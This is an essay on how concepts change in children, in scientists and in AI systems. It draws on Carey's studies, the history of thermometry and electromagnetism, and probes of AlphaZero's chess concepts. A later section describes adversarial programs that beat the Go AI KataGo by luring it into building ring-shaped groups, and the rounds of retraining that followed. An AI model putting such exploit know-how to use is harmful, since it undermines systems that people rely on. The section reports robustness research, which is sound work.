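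Smith and colleagues used three tasks to test the children's understanding of density. In the first, the children practised telling steel from aluminium with pairs of equal size, then sorted ten new blocks, all wrapped in yellow paper, into a steel "family" and an aluminium "family". The smallest steel blocks weighed less than the largest aluminium ones, so a child who went by weight alone would misplace some. In the other two tasks, the children had to say which of two wrapped blocks was steel, and which of two unwrapped cylinders was made of "a heavier kind of stuff". Smith and colleagues then classified each child's answers across all three tasks.

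| Age | Children | Weight only, or no clear use of density | Weight and density mixed | Density distinct from weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 18 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 5 | 18 | 3 | 15 | 0 |
| 6–7 | 12 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| 8–9 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

Children's concept of heaviness comes to mix several meanings before it splits into separate concepts. To many of the youngest children, "heavy" meant only that a thing felt heavy. By five, most also used it for things that were heavy for their size, without noticing that this was a different meaning.

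If these children had both concepts and only found it hard to judge by hand whether a block was heavy for its size, they should have done better with the unwrapped cylinders, where they could see which was brass and which was wood, but only the eight- and nine-year-olds did. Kloos (2010) argues more generally that a child's performance depends on both knowledge and task, so no experiment can isolate a mental structure that doesn't distinguish density from heaviness. There is some support for this in the data, as children with mixed answers were more likely to place a block correctly if they had recently handled one of similar size in the other metal. That makes any one child's classification uncertain, but it doesn't explain why the pattern changes so regularly with age.

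Three quarters of the four- to six-year-olds whom Smith and colleagues interviewed said that a Styrofoam ball weighs nothing. Almost half consistently said the same of a grain of rice and a small piece of playdough, and added that one grain would not make a pile of rice heavier, although many grains would. These answers are consistent if weight is what you feel in your hand, since you can feel a pile of rice but not a single grain, though to an adult they contradict each other. Most of the older children said that everything weighs something.

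Children give up the earlier view at quite different ages. When TERC, an American organisation that develops science and mathematics teaching, asked pupils starting third grade, at about eight, about a visible speck of clay, about 90 per cent said it weighed nothing. Many of the children in the 1985 study went to a private school, and the questions were different, so its ages are a poor guide to children in general.

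### How "seven" gets its meaning

In *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts*, Carey (2004) calls the process that creates such concepts "bootstrapping". Her most detailed example is the whole numbers.

Babies have one system that compares amounts roughly and another that keeps exact track of individual objects, but only up to about three. Carey and Lisa Feigenson put crackers into two buckets, one at a time, while babies of ten to twelve months watched. The babies crawled to the bucket with more when the choice was one cracker versus two, or two versus three, but chose at random when it was one versus four. Neither system can represent exactly seven. Carey says that adults in cultures without tallies or a list of number words can't think about exact quantities above four either.

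Many two-year-olds can recite the numbers to ten before they know what most of the words mean. Karen Wynn, then Carey's student, tested children's understanding by asking them to hand her a certain number of objects. A typical two-year-old gives one object when asked for one, and grabs a handful when asked for any other number. Such a child takes at least six months to learn "two", and more months to learn "three" and "four". After that, she begins to use counting to find out how many things there are.

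Carey's account of what happens in between runs as follows.

1. The child memorises "one, two, three, four, five…" as a list. The words have an order but no other meaning, so they are placeholders.
2. She learns what the first three or four words mean, one at a time, by connecting them with small sets that she can already keep track of.
3. She notices a coincidence. When she counts a small set, the last word she says is also the word for how many there are.
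4. She lines up two kinds of "next". The next word in the list goes with a set that has one more object.
5. She generalises this to every word in her list, including those that meant nothing until then. "Seven" now means one more than six.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that nobody can acquire a fundamentally new concept by learning. In his view, learning a concept means forming a hypothesis about what it applies to and testing it on examples. A child learning "seven" would have to hypothesize that the word applies to sets of seven things, which she can't do without already having the concept of seven. He concluded that people can learn only combinations of concepts they already have, and that the simple ones must be innate.

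Carey answers that the child starts with a word that has a place in a list, not with a hypothesis about seven. The word acquires its meaning when the child connects the list with sets of things. Carey also counts split concepts as counterexamples to Fodor. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Beyond the building blocks model*, agree with her that people can learn new basic concepts, but they think that bootstrapping is several processes and that other processes can also produce such concepts.

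Fodor's side still has a good reply. In the last step, the child has to think that the next word stands for one more object. If she can think that, she has what she needs to construct seven, so seven was a combination of concepts she already had. Carey herself later saw a "nagging problem" here. The babies' two systems together don't provide enough to construct the integers of mathematics. Logicians can construct those from a single numerical notion and a good deal of logic, and Carey went on to study how much logic babies have.

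Even if Fodor is right and everything needed for the concept of seven is innate, the child still couldn't express it at two, and she needed a memorised list and many months before she could. A chess player trying to learn a machine's concept would be in the same position, whether the result counted as a new concept or as a combination of old ones that she couldn't have found by herself.

In *Giving the boot to the bootstrap* (2006), Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield argued against the last step because the child's evidence also fits number systems that aren't ours. In one such system, the number words run in a circle, so "one" comes after "ten" and a set of eleven apples has "one" apple in it. The rule that the next word means one more object holds there too, and a child who can count to ten has seen nothing that distinguishes that system from ours. If she rules it out because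 she knows that number words never start over, she already knows what the induction was supposed to teach her.

Every induction leaves odd alternatives open, but people still learn rules because they never consider most of those alternatives. Carey's claim is also more modest than the objection suggests. In her 2022 account, a child who has made the induction can represent only as many integers as her list has words. The circle and the line agree on all of those integers. They first differ at eleven, where someone can correct the distortion by telling the child the next word.

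### Khalidi's objection

In *Incommensurability in cognitive guise* (Khalidi, 1998), the philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi argues that Carey's findings about babies, life and death don't amount to incommensurability. He translates the children's words one by one. The boy means the same thing by "baby" as adults do, but has some false beliefs about worms. A child's "alive" may mean what adults call active. Only "dead" seems to match no adult word, so an interpreter would have to coin one. Needing one new word falls short of incommensurability in Kuhn's sense, which involves clusters of terms that nobody can translate separately.

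Khalidi also holds that two people either share a concept or don't. If the boy's concept only partly overlapped with his mother's, the two of them would not really disagree about worms, and there is no logic of partial contradiction to describe what they were doing instead. *Precis of the origin of concepts* (Carey, 2011) accepts that psychologists have to separate what fixes a concept's meaning from what people believe about the things it covers. Khalidi objects that Carey counts too much as part of the meaning.

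Khalidi is persuasive about "baby" but less so about "alive". A three-year-old told Carey it was funny that "statues aren't alive but you can still see them", and explained that her dead grandfather couldn't be seen. If "alive" just meant active, there would be nothing funny about a visible statue. The weight studies, which Khalidi doesn't discuss, also found something more like a cluster of unusual concepts. Along with their unusual notion of weight, many of the younger children took "made of" to mean "constructed from", and some said that a shadow is made of "you and the sun". But Carey admits she knows of no child's word as foreign to adults as "phlogiston".

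If Khalidi is right, learners have less to learn than Carey thinks. But his method gives an interpreter who has settled on translating "baby" as "baby" no reason to look further. The boy's mother would have kept believing that he meant what she meant if she hadn't asked about worms.

### People inside the Earth

Adults tell children that the Earth is round, but the ground looks flat. In *Mental models of the earth*, Stella Vosniadou and William Brewer (1992) investigated how children interpret this conflicting information. They interviewed 60 children in Illinois, 20 each from first, third and fifth grade, asking them to draw the Earth and answer questions such as where they would end up if they walked in a straight line for many days.

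Most of the children said that the Earth was round, but only 23 of the 60 answered consistently as if people lived all over the outside of a ball. Twelve described a hollow sphere, with people living on flat ground inside it. Eight described two Earths, a flat one under their feet and a round one in the sky. Four described a sphere flattened where people live, two described a flat Earth, and the other 11 mixed several models. Vosniadou and Brewer concluded that many children had fitted what they were told around two assumptions, that the ground is flat and that things without support fall down. In the hollow sphere model, for example, the Earth is round, but people live on flat ground and don't fall off.

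This would be a clear case of distortion. A child who believes the Earth is hollow gives the right answer to "What shape is the Earth?" but the wrong answer to almost everything that follows from it. Carey cites the study as a case in which children need a new category. They have to start thinking of the Earth as a planet instead of as the ground everything else stands on.

Other psychologists suspected that the way children were questioned had affected the results. Gavin Nobes and colleagues, including Georgia Panagiotaki and Michael Siegal, had 167 British children aged four to eight choose among plastic models and answer questions with fixed alternatives (2003). Even the younger children knew something about the Earth. The children's combinations of answers were about what one would expect if they had learned separate facts, and showed no sign of a consistent model such as the hollow sphere.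 Siegal, George Butterworth and Peter Newcombe (2004) used a similar method with children in Australia and England. The Australian children, who learn about the Earth earlier in school, usually did better. They most often answered as if people could live all over a round Earth without falling off.

Nobes and Panagiotaki (2007) then gave the drawing task to 350 adults. Fewer than half of the adults' pictures were scientifically correct, and some looked just like the children's drawings that researchers had taken as evidence of a naive model. The adults said they had found the instructions confusing. Probably few of them thought people live inside the Earth, and children probably found the task even harder.

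The critics' method can overstate what children understand, because a child who has seen a globe in a classroom can pick one out of a row of models without being able to say why Australians don't fall off. So some children may well think the Earth is hollow, but the figure of 12 out of 60 is not reliable. The adults' results are more useful, because they show why it is worth giving the same test to people who certainly have a concept before concluding that learners have distorted it.

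### What made teaching succeed

DiSessa's *A History of Conceptual Change Research* lists matter and density among the topics that conventional teaching usually fails to get across. Carey attributes this failure more to the ideas pupils already have than to what they lack. A child who thinks of weight as how heavy something feels can easily understand a lesson that says "steel is heavier than aluminium" without changing her concept of weight.

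One remedy is to find a case where the old concept conflicts with something else the learner accepts. A teacher can ask pupils to imagine half a grain of rice, then half of that, and so on, until most of them agree that the piece weighs 0 grams. But a pile of rice that weighs 2 grams can't consist of pieces that weigh nothing.

In *Young children learn equally from real and thought experiments*, Bascandziev and Carey (2022) studied 119 children aged about six and seven, more than half of whom said at first that a grain of rice weighs nothing. Some of them watched an experimenter balance a card on a row of wooden sticks and put grains of rice on one side until it toppled. This took about nine grains with six sticks, about four with three sticks, and one with a single stick. The other 60 children only imagined the experiment, and 51 of them predicted that one grain would tip the card on a single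 stick. Afterwards, about 80 per cent of each group said that a grain weighs something, and both groups also improved somewhat on questions about sugar and playdough.

The imagined version worked because the children's sense of how cards balance was more accurate than their stated belief about rice. Chess players can't count on having a similarly accurate intuition when they study a program that calculates further ahead than they do. The experimenters repeated their questions in the same session, so the study doesn't show how long the change lasted. A child can also learn that rice weighs something without distinguishing weight from density.

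To teach density, Smith and Wiser gave pupils something more like the memorised number list. Pupils changed the number of boxes on a computer screen and the number of dots in each, and worked out how these determined the total number of dots. They then used the picture as a model in which boxes stood for volume, dots for weight, and dots per box for density. This way, they could learn how the three quantities are related before they had a clear idea of density. Carey reports that courses built on such models did better than standard ones, and in one case better than a closely matched course without them.

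In a study Carey describes, children who were better at switching between rules and holding back a first response made more progress in a course on basic biology. Their vocabulary instead predicted how many "fun facts" they learned, such as that octopus blood is blue.

TERC's third-grade course combined several of these methods. TERC's *The Child's Ideas for Grade 3, 2. Investigating Weight* reports that pupils come to trust a balance scale more than their hands, and to treat weight as an exact number of paper clips that stays the same unless somebody adds or removes material. They also marked weights on a line and considered what happens to a 4-gram piece of clay when you keep halving it. The share who said that a tiny speck of clay both takes up space and has weight rose from under 10 per cent to 60 per cent in a year. At the end of third grade, pupils who hadn't taken the course answered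 much as the others had at the beginning.

The course did less to teach pupils that there are countless possible weights between any two. TERC's interviewers showed pupils two balls of clay, weighing 40 and 120 grams, and asked how many different weights there could be in between. About four in five third graders said only a few, typically one, two or three, whether or not they had taken the course. By fifth grade, 20 per cent of those who had taken it and 17 per cent of the others realised that there were too many to count.

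## How do scientists and other adults cross a conceptual divide?

The pupils who learned to tell weight from density had teachers who already knew the difference, but someone has to be the first to draw each such distinction. Scientists first distinguished heat from temperature in the eighteenth century, recently enough that we can still read what earlier scientists wrote.

If you pour two identical cups of tea into one pot, the pot holds twice as much heat as a single cup, but the tea is no hotter. Heat adds up when you combine things, as weight does, but temperature, like density, does not. Carey once read a one-line remark by Kuhn that physicists before Joseph Black had not separated heat from temperature. She asked him how he knew, and how anybody could think with a concept that merged them. Kuhn answered that he was only repeating other historians, and that she would have to do the history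 herself.

### Thermometers in Florence

Kuhn sent Carey to a book by the Accademia del Cimento, a scientific academy in seventeenth-century Florence whose members called themselves the Experimenters. The book describes what happens when heat or cold enters a substance and makes it expand, contract, freeze, melt or boil. The Experimenters thought of heat and cold as two different substances. Marianne Wiser, who had moved from physics to cognitive science, led the resulting study, which she and Carey published in 1983.

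Wiser and Carey first took "degree of heat" to mean the temperature of whatever was melting or boiling, so the tables in the book made no sense to them. On about the thirtieth reading, Wiser noticed that the Experimenters had put the thermometer in the source of the heat or cold, not in the substance itself, because they wanted to know how strong the source was.

They often judged this strength by how fast the thermometer changed. A modern physicist wouldn't, because a thermometer rises much faster in hot water than in air of the same temperature. Someone who judges by speed will therefore rank the water as the stronger source, and has no way to say that the water and the air are equal in one respect and different in another.

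Carey adds that the number of degrees meant nothing, since the academy had 400-degree and 100-degree thermometers and calibrated neither kind to a fixed point such as the freezing point of water. She seems to overstate this, since according to Museo Galileo's *Thermometric scales of the Accademia del Cimento*, melting ice was the lower reference point, at 13.5 degrees on the 50-degree thermometer. The makers set the upper point more crudely, at the level the alcohol reached in the summer sun.

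The single concept was quite useful. Museo Galileo's *The Thermometers of the Accademia* reports that a network of weather stations used the academy's matched instruments. The Experimenters also tested whether a mirror reflects the cold of ice as it reflects the heat of embers, a sensible question if cold is a substance. But they had no measure of how much heat had passed between objects, and because they put the thermometer in the heat source, they weren't tracking the temperature of the object being heated.

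John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, found this hard to believe. In a letter to Carey, McCarthy (1983) pointed out that everyone knows a little cold water hardly cools a lot of hot water. He argued that people need one quantity that depends on the amount of water and one that doesn't to make sense of mixtures, and asked, "How then did they manage to remain confused?"

Perhaps they managed because the experiments Carey describes were about sources and their effects, not mixtures. But even mixtures can be predicted without a separate concept of heat. One litre of water at 80 degrees mixed with three litres at 20 degrees comes out at 35. The hot litre loses 45 degrees, and the three cold litres gain 15 each, which also makes 45. Someone who believes that degrees are a substance that moves from hot water to cold will get this right every time. She does need to distinguish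 degrees per litre from total degrees, so McCarthy has a point.

### Joseph Black's ice

That belief fails when the two liquids are different. Black, a Scottish chemist, described in his lectures a case where water at 100 degrees Fahrenheit is mixed with an equal volume of mercury at 150. If degrees moved from the mercury to the water, the mixture would settle at 125, but Black gave the result as 120. The mercury has lost 30 degrees, and the water has gained only 20. Either ten degrees have vanished, or the mercury gives the water something other than degrees. Black chose the second explanation and concluded that the same quantity of heat warms mercury more than it warms an equal volume of water.

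In another experiment, he hung two similar glass vessels in a large room at 47 degrees. One contained ice-cold water, and the other contained the same weight of ice. The water warmed from 33 to 40 degrees in half an hour. The ice took ten and a half hours to melt and reach 40. Black assumed that the air supplied heat to both vessels at about the same rate, so the ice must have received 21 times as much as the water, or enough to warm that much water by 147 degrees. Only 8 of those degrees showed on the thermometer, as the rise from 32 to 40. The other 139 had gone into melting the ice. (The modern figure is about 144.)

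Joseph Black called the heat that melts ice without warming it latent heat. A person with one concept for both heat and temperature has to say that the melting ice was getting hotter for hours and also that it wasn't. The Experimenters of the Accademia del Cimento in Florence knew that ice melts, but they had never had to compare the amount of heat going into it with the rise on the thermometer.

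### Maxwell's whirlpools

Black already had the words "heat" and "temperature", but the concept James Clerk Maxwell arrived at a century later had no name. Michael Faraday had already spoken of a "magnetic field", but he meant roughly the region in which a magnet has effects. The philosopher Nancy Nersessian has reconstructed how Maxwell got from that idea to the modern concept, mainly from Maxwell's 1861 and 1862 papers.

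Iron filings near a magnet settle along curves, which Faraday called lines of force. These lines behave as if each were pulling itself shorter and pushing its neighbours away. Maxwell asked what kind of material would do that, and imagined a fluid full of tiny whirlpools, each spinning around a line of force. A spinning blob of fluid widens around the middle and shortens along its axis, so the whirlpools would push sideways and pull lengthwise, as the lines seem to.

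Neighbouring whirlpools spin in the same direction, so their surfaces would grind against each other where they touch. Engineers solve this problem by putting an idle wheel between two gears, and Maxwell put layers of tiny rolling balls between the whirlpools. He then noticed that balls moving along a wire could represent an electric current. A whirlpool that speeds up also drives the balls beside it, which would explain why a changing magnetic field produces a current. The balls he had needed to make the mechanism run also gave him a connection between electricity and magnetism.

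Next Maxwell made the whirlpools slightly elastic, so that the balls in an insulator could shift a little and spring back. An elastic material can carry waves. He calculated their speed from electrical measurements and got 193,088 miles per second, close to the 195,647 that Hippolyte Fizeau had measured for light. He concluded that light consists of waves in the same medium.

Maxwell called the rolling balls "somewhat awkward" and didn't claim that they exist. When he published the theory again in 1865, he left out both balls and whirlpools. He kept the equations, and the idea that the space around a magnet has a state of its own and contains energy. (He still thought that some material filled that space. Later physicists dropped that too.)

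The balls served some of the same purpose as the memorised list of number words in Carey's bootstrapping, because Maxwell could reason with them before he knew what they stood for. Historians have disputed whether he made discoveries this way or fitted the models to results he already had. Nersessian thinks he reasoned with the models. Her general view, as Arabatzis and Kindi describe it in *The Problem of Conceptual Change in the Philosophy and History of Science*, is that scientists build new concepts while solving particular problems, with the help of analogies, drawings, idealisations and thought experiments.

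On this view, the divide looks impassable only to someone who compares its two ends and ignores the steps between them. Newton's "mass" and Einstein's "mass" are different concepts, but physicists got from one to the other through several theories of electricity, each a reasonable answer to some problem. People who learn from other people often have a teacher who can lead them through the steps. Someone who has only her own concept and a machine's finished one would have to invent the steps herself, as Maxwell did.

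### Do coats produce heat?

Many adults have been taught that a coat only keeps heat in. The older idea that coats are a source of warmth seems to survive the lesson. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, asked 65 college students to judge 200 statements as true or false, as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy. The statements came in sets of four, such as this one:

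| Statement | Everyday view | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Ovens produce heat | True | True |
| Rain produces heat | False | False |
| Coats produce heat | True | False |
| Pressure produces heat | False | True |

The statements came in five sets for each of ten fields, including fractions, germs, astronomy and evolution. If learning science erases the everyday view, the last two statements in a set should be no harder than the first two.

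In every field, the students found statements harder when science and the everyday view disagree about them. On average, they were right about 63 per cent of these statements, compared with 84 per cent of those on which the two views agree. They also took longer to answer, about 3.8 seconds rather than 3.4. The delay was too small in two of the fields to rule out chance, but in the other eight it remained when Shtulman and Valcarcel counted only correct answers.

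Some of this has a simpler explanation. In evolution and mechanics, the students got about half of the counterintuitive statements right, which is what they would have scored by guessing. Many of them had probably never learned the scientific concept, so the old one could not have survived beneath it. Some sets of statements also differ in ways other than whether they agree with intuition. For example, "coral is alive" takes more thought than "fish are alive", regardless of what someone believed as a child.

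Testing people who certainly have the new concepts is therefore important. In *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, Shtulman and Harrington (2016) gave the same 200 statements to 104 students and 48 older adults, including 10 science professors.

| Group | People | Drop in accuracy on counterintuitive statements | Extra time for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 104 | 18 points | 0.36 s |
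| Older adults who were not professors | 27 | 20 points | 0.72 s |
| Humanities professors | 11 | 13 points | 0.82 s |
| Science professors | 10 | 9 points | 0.46 s |

The science professors made the fewest errors, but they still slowed down. Shtulman and Harrington found no reliable difference between their delay and that of the other older adults. But with ten people, they could easily have missed one, and the professors' delay was the shortest of the three groups. Most of the statements were also outside any one professor's field. Other researchers have tested scientists in their own field, and Shtulman and Harrington report that biologists who have to answer quickly take longer to judge that a plant is alive than that an animal is, and make more mistakes about plants.

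The evidence from illness is harder to explain away. When asked what it means to be alive, people with Alzheimer's disease tend to mention movement, and they often judge that the sun is alive and flowers aren't, as young children do. Healthy people of the same age seldom give so many of these answers, but Carey and her colleagues found that some return in them too. These people still understood biology. Their errors went with a weaker ability to switch between rules and hold back a first response, the same abilities that had helped children learn biology.

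Everyday life also keeps the old concepts in use. People still say that the sun rises, and a coat still feels warm. Shtulman and Young note in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition* that adults are slower to agree that bubbles have weight than that bricks do. Adults probably have little reason to practise the scientific answer, since they rarely need to know what a bubble weighs.

Adults may still acquire a new concept faithfully even if the old one persists. The science professors usually gave the right answer, and people can learn a second language even though the first still comes to mind. But a late learner may have to hold back the old concept each time she uses the new one. A chess player who learned a machine's concept at thirty might apply it well in an hour of analysis but not in a five-minute game, so some tests of what she has learned should be timed.

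Shtulman and Valcarcel also expected more conflict over concepts that people usually learn later. The students' accuracy fits this modestly, dropping by an average of 23 points in the fields people master in their teens or later and 19 in the others. Shtulman and Valcarcel report the same pattern for the delays, but the delays they list for each field show the opposite, about 0.30 seconds for the later fields and 0.38 for the earlier ones. So it remains unclear whether an old concept interferes more when people learn the new one late.

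### Are children like scientists?

Carey holds that "undifferentiated" means exactly the same thing whether she is describing a child's concept of weight and density or the Experimenters' concept of heat and temperature. Greiffenhagen and Sherman (2008), in *Kuhn and conceptual change*, think that such comparisons rest on a misreading of Kuhn. Kuhn wrote about communities, whereas Piaget, whom educators like to pair with him, studied individual children. A scientific revolution can take place in a community without any individual going through one. Copernicus himself proposed what he saw as a small change to the old astronomy, and his system made few converts for almost a century after his death.

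Piaget and Kuhn also had different ideas of progress. For Piaget, a child at a later stage can do everything she could do before, and more. Kuhn thought that a new theory usually can't explain some things the old one could. He also didn't describe science students as going through revolutions, because the theory they learn is their first.

Greiffenhagen and Sherman's deeper objection is that children have no theory to give up. They argue that common sense is a loose collection of useful facts, and that people don't use it to explain nature. Someone who plans to get up early and watch the sun rise is not claiming that the sun goes around the earth. An accountant and a pupil can describe the same library book, one by its price and the other by how hard it is to read, without contradicting each other. If a child tells a psychologist that she can see in a completely dark room, she may just be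 reporting what happens in her bedroom at night.

In *The baby in the lab-coat*, Faucher, Mallon and colleagues object to the psychologist Alison Gopnik's claim that the same mental processes are at work in children and scientists. They argue that her account neglects the social setting in which human minds operate.

Carey compares the structure of two sets of concepts, so it doesn't matter whether a child or a scientific community holds them. Her comparison doesn't depend on Gopnik's claim or on Piaget's stages. As a student, she noticed that nobody credits Lavoisier with better logic than Priestley, and concluded that children too might be changing their theory of matter rather than their powers of reasoning. Nersessian and other critics of Kuhn add that his account leaves out how the change comes about. A community can't adopt the concept of a field until somebody has thought of it, and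 there is no reason to believe that scientists think with different mental abilities from other people.

The timing experiments also make it hard to maintain that common sense and science never compete. Greiffenhagen and Sherman could answer that people say coats are warm, not that coats produce heat, and that the experimenters created the conflict by asking. That may be true of some statements, but Shtulman and Harrington found delays for at least four of the five concepts they tested in each field, and a collection of unrelated facts would hardly interfere so regularly. In *Is heat hot?*, Wiser and Amin (2001) report success with lessons that integrated the everyday view of heat into the scientific one. They connect this with young adolescents' difficulty in treating the two views as equally valid alternatives, which is roughly the approach Greiffenhagen and Sherman favor.

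Greiffenhagen and Sherman are right that the history of science is a poor guide to how long one person needs to change her concepts, or whether she will manage at all, because a scientific community can wait for a new generation. History is a safer guide to what the learner has to change. Wiser and Smith used it that way when they taught heat and temperature with the same dots and boxes that had worked for weight and density.

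### What the Experimenters left behind

Wiser needed about thirty readings to understand the Experimenters, but she had a lot of help. They wrote their book for other people to follow. They felt heat and cold through the same kind of skin as hers, and they cared about the weather. Some of their instruments survive, including a thermometer from about 1660 owned by National Museums Scotland. When the tables made no sense, she could ask what a sensible person with such a thermometer would have been trying to find out. Scientists also train pupils, who can tell a newcomer when she is misusing a word.

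AlphaZero wrote no book and taught no pupils. There are plenty of its games and activations to study, but it didn't produce them to be understood, and it never had a human purpose that a reader could guess. People who study it do have one advantage over Wiser, because they can give it a new position whenever they like and see what it does, whereas nobody can ask the Experimenters to change an experiment.

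## Does a system trained without human examples arrive at our categories?

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, by Thomas McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tests whether the network's activations correspond to concepts that chess players already have. If most of the program's categories are ones we already use, a person learning from it only has to learn the others.

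### Probing for human concepts

McGrath and colleagues treated a concept as a formula that gives each position a number, such as 1 or 0 for "has both bishops" or a score for "king safety". They took many of the formulas from Stockfish 8, a strong chess program with handwritten evaluation rules, and added 116 of their own. They then computed the formulas for positions from recorded human games and noted the network's activations for the same positions at each of its 20 layers.

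A probe is a simple model that estimates the formula's number with a weighted sum of a layer's 16,384 activations. Training adjusts the weights to bring the sum close to that number, with a penalty that keeps most of the weights at zero. McGrath and colleagues scored each probe on positions it had not been trained on.

The probe has to be simple because the board already determines all of these concepts. A complex enough probe could compute king safety from a bare list of pieces, so it would succeed with any network. A simple probe can succeed only if the network has already computed most of what the concept requires. As a check, McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the raw board and on the network before training, and trained others to predict random numbers instead of a concept. The probes for random numbers failed everywhere.

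Many of the others succeeded. From about the tenth layer of the trained network, a probe accounted for more than 75 per cent of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Other probes could detect whether a player was in check, could capture the enemy queen, or was threatened with checkmate on the next move. For most of these concepts, the probes were inaccurate until about 32,000 of the million training steps, and then improved quickly. A second training run, started from different random weights, gave much the same results.

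McGrath and colleagues tried to predict the network's estimate of who would win, using only the difference between the two players' counts of each kind of piece. After the network had trained for about 128,000 steps, the weights that best predicted its estimate were close to the piece values that beginners learn from books, such as five pawns for a rook.

The probes barely detected some concepts. According to the 2021 version of the study, many of these concerned pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. The network may still represent these concepts. There are usually more pawns than other pieces, so information about pawns may be spread over many activations, and the penalty discourages a probe from using many.

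AlphaZero's network tracks something like king safety, which is more interesting than its ability to recognise check. Check is part of the rules, and a program that couldn't recognise it would play badly, whereas the rules don't mention king safety. But the probe compares the network with Stockfish's formula for king safety, and a grandmaster's idea of a safe king might differ from both.

### Kramnik's games and five centuries of openings

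Before he saw any of these results, Kramnik studied games between versions of AlphaZero saved at different points in training. He concluded that the version from step 16,000 lost because it valued pieces too crudely. The version from step 32,000 valued pieces well but misjudged attacks on the king, and the next two versions each judged them better. The measurements similarly suggest that AlphaZero learned piece values before king safety and mobility. Human beginners also start with piece values.

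Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics before long-term strategy. To test this, the team had the saved versions play from ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones. Between steps 32,000 and 64,000, the program gained 365 rating points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. This small difference is at best weak support for his view.

McGrath and colleagues also compared AlphaZero's training with the history of human chess, and found that AlphaZero narrowed its range of first moves while people widened theirs. At the start of training, the network gave all 20 possible first moves about the same probability. By the end, its choices were about as varied as if it were choosing evenly among seven moves. In surviving games from before 1800, nearly everyone began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and players took up a wider range of openings only later. McGrath and colleagues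 caution that the human records come mostly from fairly strong players, while AlphaZero's include its games as a beginner.

Different training runs of the program didn't always settle on the same move. In an opening called the Ruy Lopez, Black has two main replies. Players long thought one of them, the Berlin defence, was slightly worse, until Kramnik championed it at the top level. Two of four training runs gave the Berlin defence a probability of about 90 per cent, and the other two favoured the older reply almost as strongly. So different runs can develop similar concepts but choose different moves, at least where both moves are good.

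### What a successful probe leaves open

If all of Ann's iron tiles are heavy and none of the others are, a probe that looked for "iron" in her brain would succeed even though her concept is "heavy tiles". It would succeed even on new tiles from the same box. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that the network, too, may compute something that merely correlates with the human concept. Testing a probe on fresh positions doesn't rule this out.

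All the test positions came from human games, so the probes show agreement on the cases people know best, where a distortion is hardest to notice.

The usual remedy is to change one thing and see what else changes, but this is difficult in chess. If a rook attacks a queen that is shielding its king, the queen can't move out of the way without exposing the king to check. Researchers can't make the queen safe from capture without changing something else about the position. They can instead change the network's activations directly, but this may put the network into a state that no real position would produce, and they would then learn little from its next move.

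A network may also contain information it doesn't use. Stockfish has a term called "imbalance" for the combination of pieces on each side. Probes could read it from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last one, and it barely helped predict the network's estimate of who would win. The network may use it for some other intermediate step, or it may be a by-product.

The result for Stockfish's threat formula is harder to interpret. As AlphaZero improved, probes for this formula became more accurate at first and then less accurate. The stronger network may store threats in a form that a simple probe can't read, or it may evaluate them differently from the formula. Only the second explanation would mean that the network had moved away from a human concept, and the probe results don't show which is correct.

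### The rings that KataGo misjudged

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Players must constantly judge which groups are safe. KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly by self-play, does this well enough to beat any professional in an ordinary game.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting by getting KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group and then capturing it. KataGo usually estimated its own chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

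The attacking program was otherwise bad at Go, and amateurs beat it easily. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from its games and won more than 90 per cent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a professional almost certain to beat anyone.

KataGo must have something that works like our concept of a "safe group", or it couldn't beat professionals. But its version gives a different answer from ours when the group is a ring. More calculation helps somewhat, as we would expect if KataGo had the right concept and only miscalculated, the way people do when they lose count. But KataGo still lost 72 per cent of its games when it searched through ten million steps before each move, which takes over an hour on good home equipment.

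KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attack soon stopped working. Wang and colleagues' program began to win again after they trained it further against the repaired version. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes two more rounds.

| KataGo version | Training against rings | Search steps per move | Games won by the newest ring attack |
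|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Five months | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | One year | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |

The attack that beat the 2024 version used a larger, oblong ring. The attacks also differed in the shape of the stones inside the ring, which matters little for correct play and doesn't confuse people. Each round of training helped KataGo against rings like those it had trained on, but the next attack used a somewhat different one. Wang and colleagues think that much more of this training might eventually make new attacks impractical to find.

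A probe for "safe group" would probably have scored well on KataGo in 2022 if the test positions came from ordinary games. Enthusiasts and professionals had been studying with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had found the ring attack before them.

### Why different minds might converge

It is still remarkable that AlphaZero arrived at anything like king safety. One explanation is that some categories are so useful that almost any capable learner will find them. In his natural abstraction hypothesis, John Wentworth extends this idea beyond chess, proposing that many kinds of minds that learn about the same environment will end up with much the same concepts.

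The theorem about Alice and Bob is an attempt to say which concepts these would be. Wentworth and Lorell call a hidden variable a "natural latent" if it meets the theorem's two conditions, which they name mediation and redundancy. In symbols, for a hidden variable Λ and observations X₁ and X₂:

- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ), so once you know Λ, one observation tells you nothing more about the other
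- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂, so either observation alone reveals Λ

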